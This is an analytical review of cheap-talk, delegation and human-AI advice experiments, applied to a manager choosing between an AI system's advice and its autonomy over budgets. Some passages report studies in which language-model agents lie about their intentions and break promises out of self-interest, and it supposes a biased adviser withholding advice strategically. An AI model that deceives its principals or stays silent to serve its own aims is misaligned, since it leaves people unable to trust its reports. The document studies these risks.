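Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory in the laboratory. One participant learned a hidden number, which had five possible values, and sent a message to another, who then chose an action. The messages carried more information, and receivers relied on them more, than in the theory's most informative equilibrium.

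If the retailer's system behaved like these senders, the manager might lose less under advice than the 308 that theory predicts for the quarterly budget. But she loses only 100 under autonomy, so her loss under advice would have to fall by more than two thirds before advice was better. Cai and Wang found no improvement close to that size, as their participants' average payoffs stayed very close to those in the most informative equilibrium. So overcommunication moves the threshold towards advice only if the listener can use the extra information.

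*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* sums up 25 years of such experiments. Senders do reveal less as their interests diverge from the receiver's, but there is little or no sign of the intervals that the theory predicts. Instead, senders add something to the true number. Many participants don't seem to allow for the discount that a sceptical receiver would apply, so a receiver who worked out the usual addition could subtract it and learn the truth.

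*Cheap Talk Games* (Hsieh and Wang, 2016) again found overcommunication, this time among Taiwanese participants, but they behaved more as the theory predicts when the hidden number had three possible values instead of five. Perhaps people find it easier to think strategically in a simpler game. If so, a very capable AI might overcommunicate less than people do, which would move the threshold back towards autonomy.

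According to *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), receivers trust messages too much in some studies, even when they know the sender's incentives, and too little in others.

### Who keeps the decision?

*Authority and communication in the laboratory* (Lai and Lim, 2012) let participants acting as principals choose between asking an informed agent for advice and delegating the decision to him fully. In one game, delegation was worse for the principal than even uninformative advice, and principals almost always kept the decision. In another, theory favoured delegation, but many principals still kept the decision. Lai and Lim suggest that these principals expected agents to be less than fully strategic and so to reveal something useful.

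Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, added limits on delegation. Their 466 participants in Amsterdam played managers and workers choosing among three projects. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three, both wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The manager could either choose the project after hearing a message from the worker, or let the worker choose from the projects the manager permitted.

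| Chance of conflict | Managers who kept the decision | Average number of projects permitted when managers had to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 63% | 2.6 |
| 40% | 65% | 1.9 |
| 60% | 71% | 1.7 |

People permitted fewer projects when conflict was more likely, as the ally principle predicts. The share who kept the decision showed no significant trend.

In a later part of the experiment, managers who delegated could not limit the worker's choice, and 85% kept the decision when the chance of conflict was 40%. This was the right choice, so it needn't reflect an attachment to authority. If workers always chose their own favourite, full delegation would earn a manager 60 points on average, while she could earn 64 by picking the same project every time without listening to anyone. At a 25% chance of conflict, full delegation would earn her 72.5 points. Keeping the decision and communicating with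 the worker would earn her 67.5 or about 74, depending on which equilibrium they reached, so it wasn't clearly a mistake.

Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed. When interests conflicted, they were open about it in only 2% to 12% of cases. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a few credulous managers may help sustain this honesty. In one situation where interests agree, a worker gains by telling the truth if just over one manager in ten believes him outright. These results favour taking advice from an AI whose aims usually match its principal's, but give less reason to trust advice from one that always wants to overspend.

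The workers also seldom punished managers for restricting them. When a manager ruled out the project they both wanted, the worker chose the worse of the remaining two in at most 10% of cases. This supports the models' assumption that a cap doesn't provoke the agent into behaving worse.

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) gives clearer evidence that people are attached to control. In the experiment, the agent had to work to become informed, and had less reason to do so if the principal kept the decision. Principals often kept authority even when they would have earned more by giving it up.

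In the worked model, an attachment to control acts like the fixed penalty for giving up control considered earlier. If the retailer's manager valued control as much as avoiding a loss of 100, she would grant autonomy only on decisions with a range above about $69,000, instead of about $35,000. She would still hand over the $1 million launch, where autonomy reduces her loss by about 3,200. The attachment makes her choose advice more often, but it doesn't improve the advice. Whether people feel the same attachment when the agent is an AI is a separate question.

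### Misjudging what an AI wants

People may give an AI too much freedom if they think its choices are closer to theirs than they are. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested whether people make this mistake, using 300 participants in the United States in January 2025. They first made nine choices about money, such as how much to bet or give away. They then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose, on average, for a busy user facing the same problems, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

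Participants could give some of 100 tokens to a stranger. They gave 27 on average and expected GPT-4o to give 32, but it gave 49. In one of the bets, they staked 32 tokens and expected GPT-4o to stake 36, but it staked 12.

He and colleagues measure such errors on a scale where 0 means that people expected the AI to choose just as people do, and 1 means that they predicted its choice correctly. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so people expected the AI to choose much as people do, which He and colleagues call *anthropomorphic projection*. They also found *self-projection*, in which people expect the AI to share their own tastes. Someone who gave away ten more tokens than average typically expected GPT-4o to give three or four more. Frequent AI users predicted no better than others.

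Nobody in the experiment delegated anything. He and colleagues derive the effect on delegation from a model in which a person can guess, pay to investigate the decision, or hand it to an AI. Let r be the share of the AI's bias that she notices, and t the distance between her tastes and the average person's. Let ρ be the share of that distance that she wrongly expects the AI to allow for. If the AI's bias averages out to zero across decisions, she delegates when

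r² × (average squared bias) + (1 − ρ)² × t²

is less than both her loss from guessing and the total cost of investigating, including any error that remains. Someone with correct beliefs has an r of 1 and a ρ of 0. A lower r or a higher ρ makes delegation look safer than it is.

These mistakes can make better alignment leave people worse off. Suppose the retailer's manager notices only half of her system's bias, and can either give it full autonomy over the quarterly budget or decide alone. If the bias is $60,000, she thinks it is $30,000 and expects to lose 900 under autonomy. That is more than the 833 she would lose by guessing, so she keeps the decision. If the developers then cut the bias to $55,000, she expects to lose 756 and gives the system autonomy. She actually loses 3,025, when she would have lost only 833 had the bias stayed at $60,000.

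Self-projection can also leave a person with fairly unusual tastes worse off than one with very unusual tastes, because the second person is less likely to imagine that the AI shares her tastes.

Both kinds of projection make people more likely to choose autonomy without making autonomy any better. The size of the effect is uncertain, because GPT-4o is an old model, it answered without reasoning first, and it had no information about the user's tastes. He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think self-projection is more likely to last, since people with different tastes can't all be right about the same answer.

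### Language models as advisers

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a setting almost the same as the worked model. They told each language model the state, its bias (up to 12% of the range) and the payoffs, then asked it to send a message to a receiver. They collected 39,569 messages from eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

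Like the human senders, the models usually announced the state plus their bias. At the largest bias, their messages conveyed about 82% of the information about the state, compared with 18% in the most informative equilibrium. The results were almost the same whether the instructions emphasised honesty or the model's own payoff.

If the retailer's system did this, a manager who knew its bias could subtract 10 and lose nothing, however wide the range. If she took its figures at face value, she would lose 100, the same as under autonomy. Advice would still be better if she were unsure of the bias. If the bias were equally likely to be 0 or 20, she could subtract 10 and lose 100, compared with 200 under autonomy. If she noticed only 15% of a bias of 10, in line with the scores that He and colleagues found, she would lose about 72. No other finding here moves the threshold so far towards advice.

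This result might not hold in a real company. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical program that had learned to decode each model's messages. With such a receiver, vague messages would have increased the sender's loss, so the models lost nothing by revealing the state. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits the sender. The results also don't show how a language model would treat another system's advice, because no model acted as the receiver.

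The experiment suggests that newer models can be strategically vague. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. Some of the reasoning models may have recalled a textbook formula instead of working out the intervals, but they could still produce the vague messages and didn't do so unprompted. The case for advice therefore depends on models not being strategically vague by default, which further training might change.

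Language models are less honest about their own plans. In the game in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), AI agents announce what they intend to do about a shared environmental problem. Some lie, and they lie more when the instructions permit deception. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) also finds agents lying about whether they will cooperate, and *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) concludes that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

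A manager who takes advice relies on what the system tells her about the market, while one who grants autonomy may rely on what it says it will do with the money. If AI systems are more truthful about facts than about their intentions, that is another reason to prefer advice, but the games are too different for a firm comparison.

### Good advice that people don't use well

Advice can also fail when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked professional radiologists to assess patients' X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated the two as independent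 although both came largely from the same image.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help. This moves the threshold towards autonomy for the cases that the AI handles better.

We can add the first of these mistakes to the worked model. Suppose the retailer's system announces the right budget plus 10, and the manager correctly subtracts 10 but then moves only 80% of the way from her own guess to that figure. The table compares her loss with the losses in the other cases, for a bias of $10,000.

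| How the decision is made | Quarterly budget (range $100,000) | Product launch (range $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague advice, as in the theory | 308 | about 3,300 |
| State plus bias, fully corrected | 0 | 0 |
| State plus bias, taken at face value | 100 | 100 |
| State plus bias, corrected, but she moves 80% of the way | 33 | about 3,330 |
| Full autonomy | 100 | 100 |

On the quarterly budget, she still does better by taking advice. On the launch, her caution hurts her about as much as a strategically vague adviser would, even though the system has told her everything she needs. If she always moves the same share of the way, her loss grows with the square of the range. To do better on the launch than she would by giving the system autonomy, she would have to move more than 96% of the way. In the quiz experiment, people seemed to adopt Claude's correct answers only about 41% of the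 time, but they knew it might be misleading them.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, adding a human decision-maker will reduce accuracy on more tasks as AI improves, which favours autonomy. But these were mostly tests of skill, with AI from 2023 or earlier and no deliberate conflict of interest, so they don't measure the harm a human decision-maker might prevent by stopping a misaligned system.

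It can also be hard to tell which tasks the AI does better. He and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and co-authors, in which access to GPT-4 made management consultants perform worse on a task that looked similar to ones GPT-4 did well. The consultants needed to know when to ignore GPT-4. He and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Noti and Chen, who built a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help. People made better decisions with this system than with one that always gave advice. This strengthens the case for advice when the system shares its user's aims, but a biased system that could choose when to speak might stay silent whenever the user's mistake served the system's aims.
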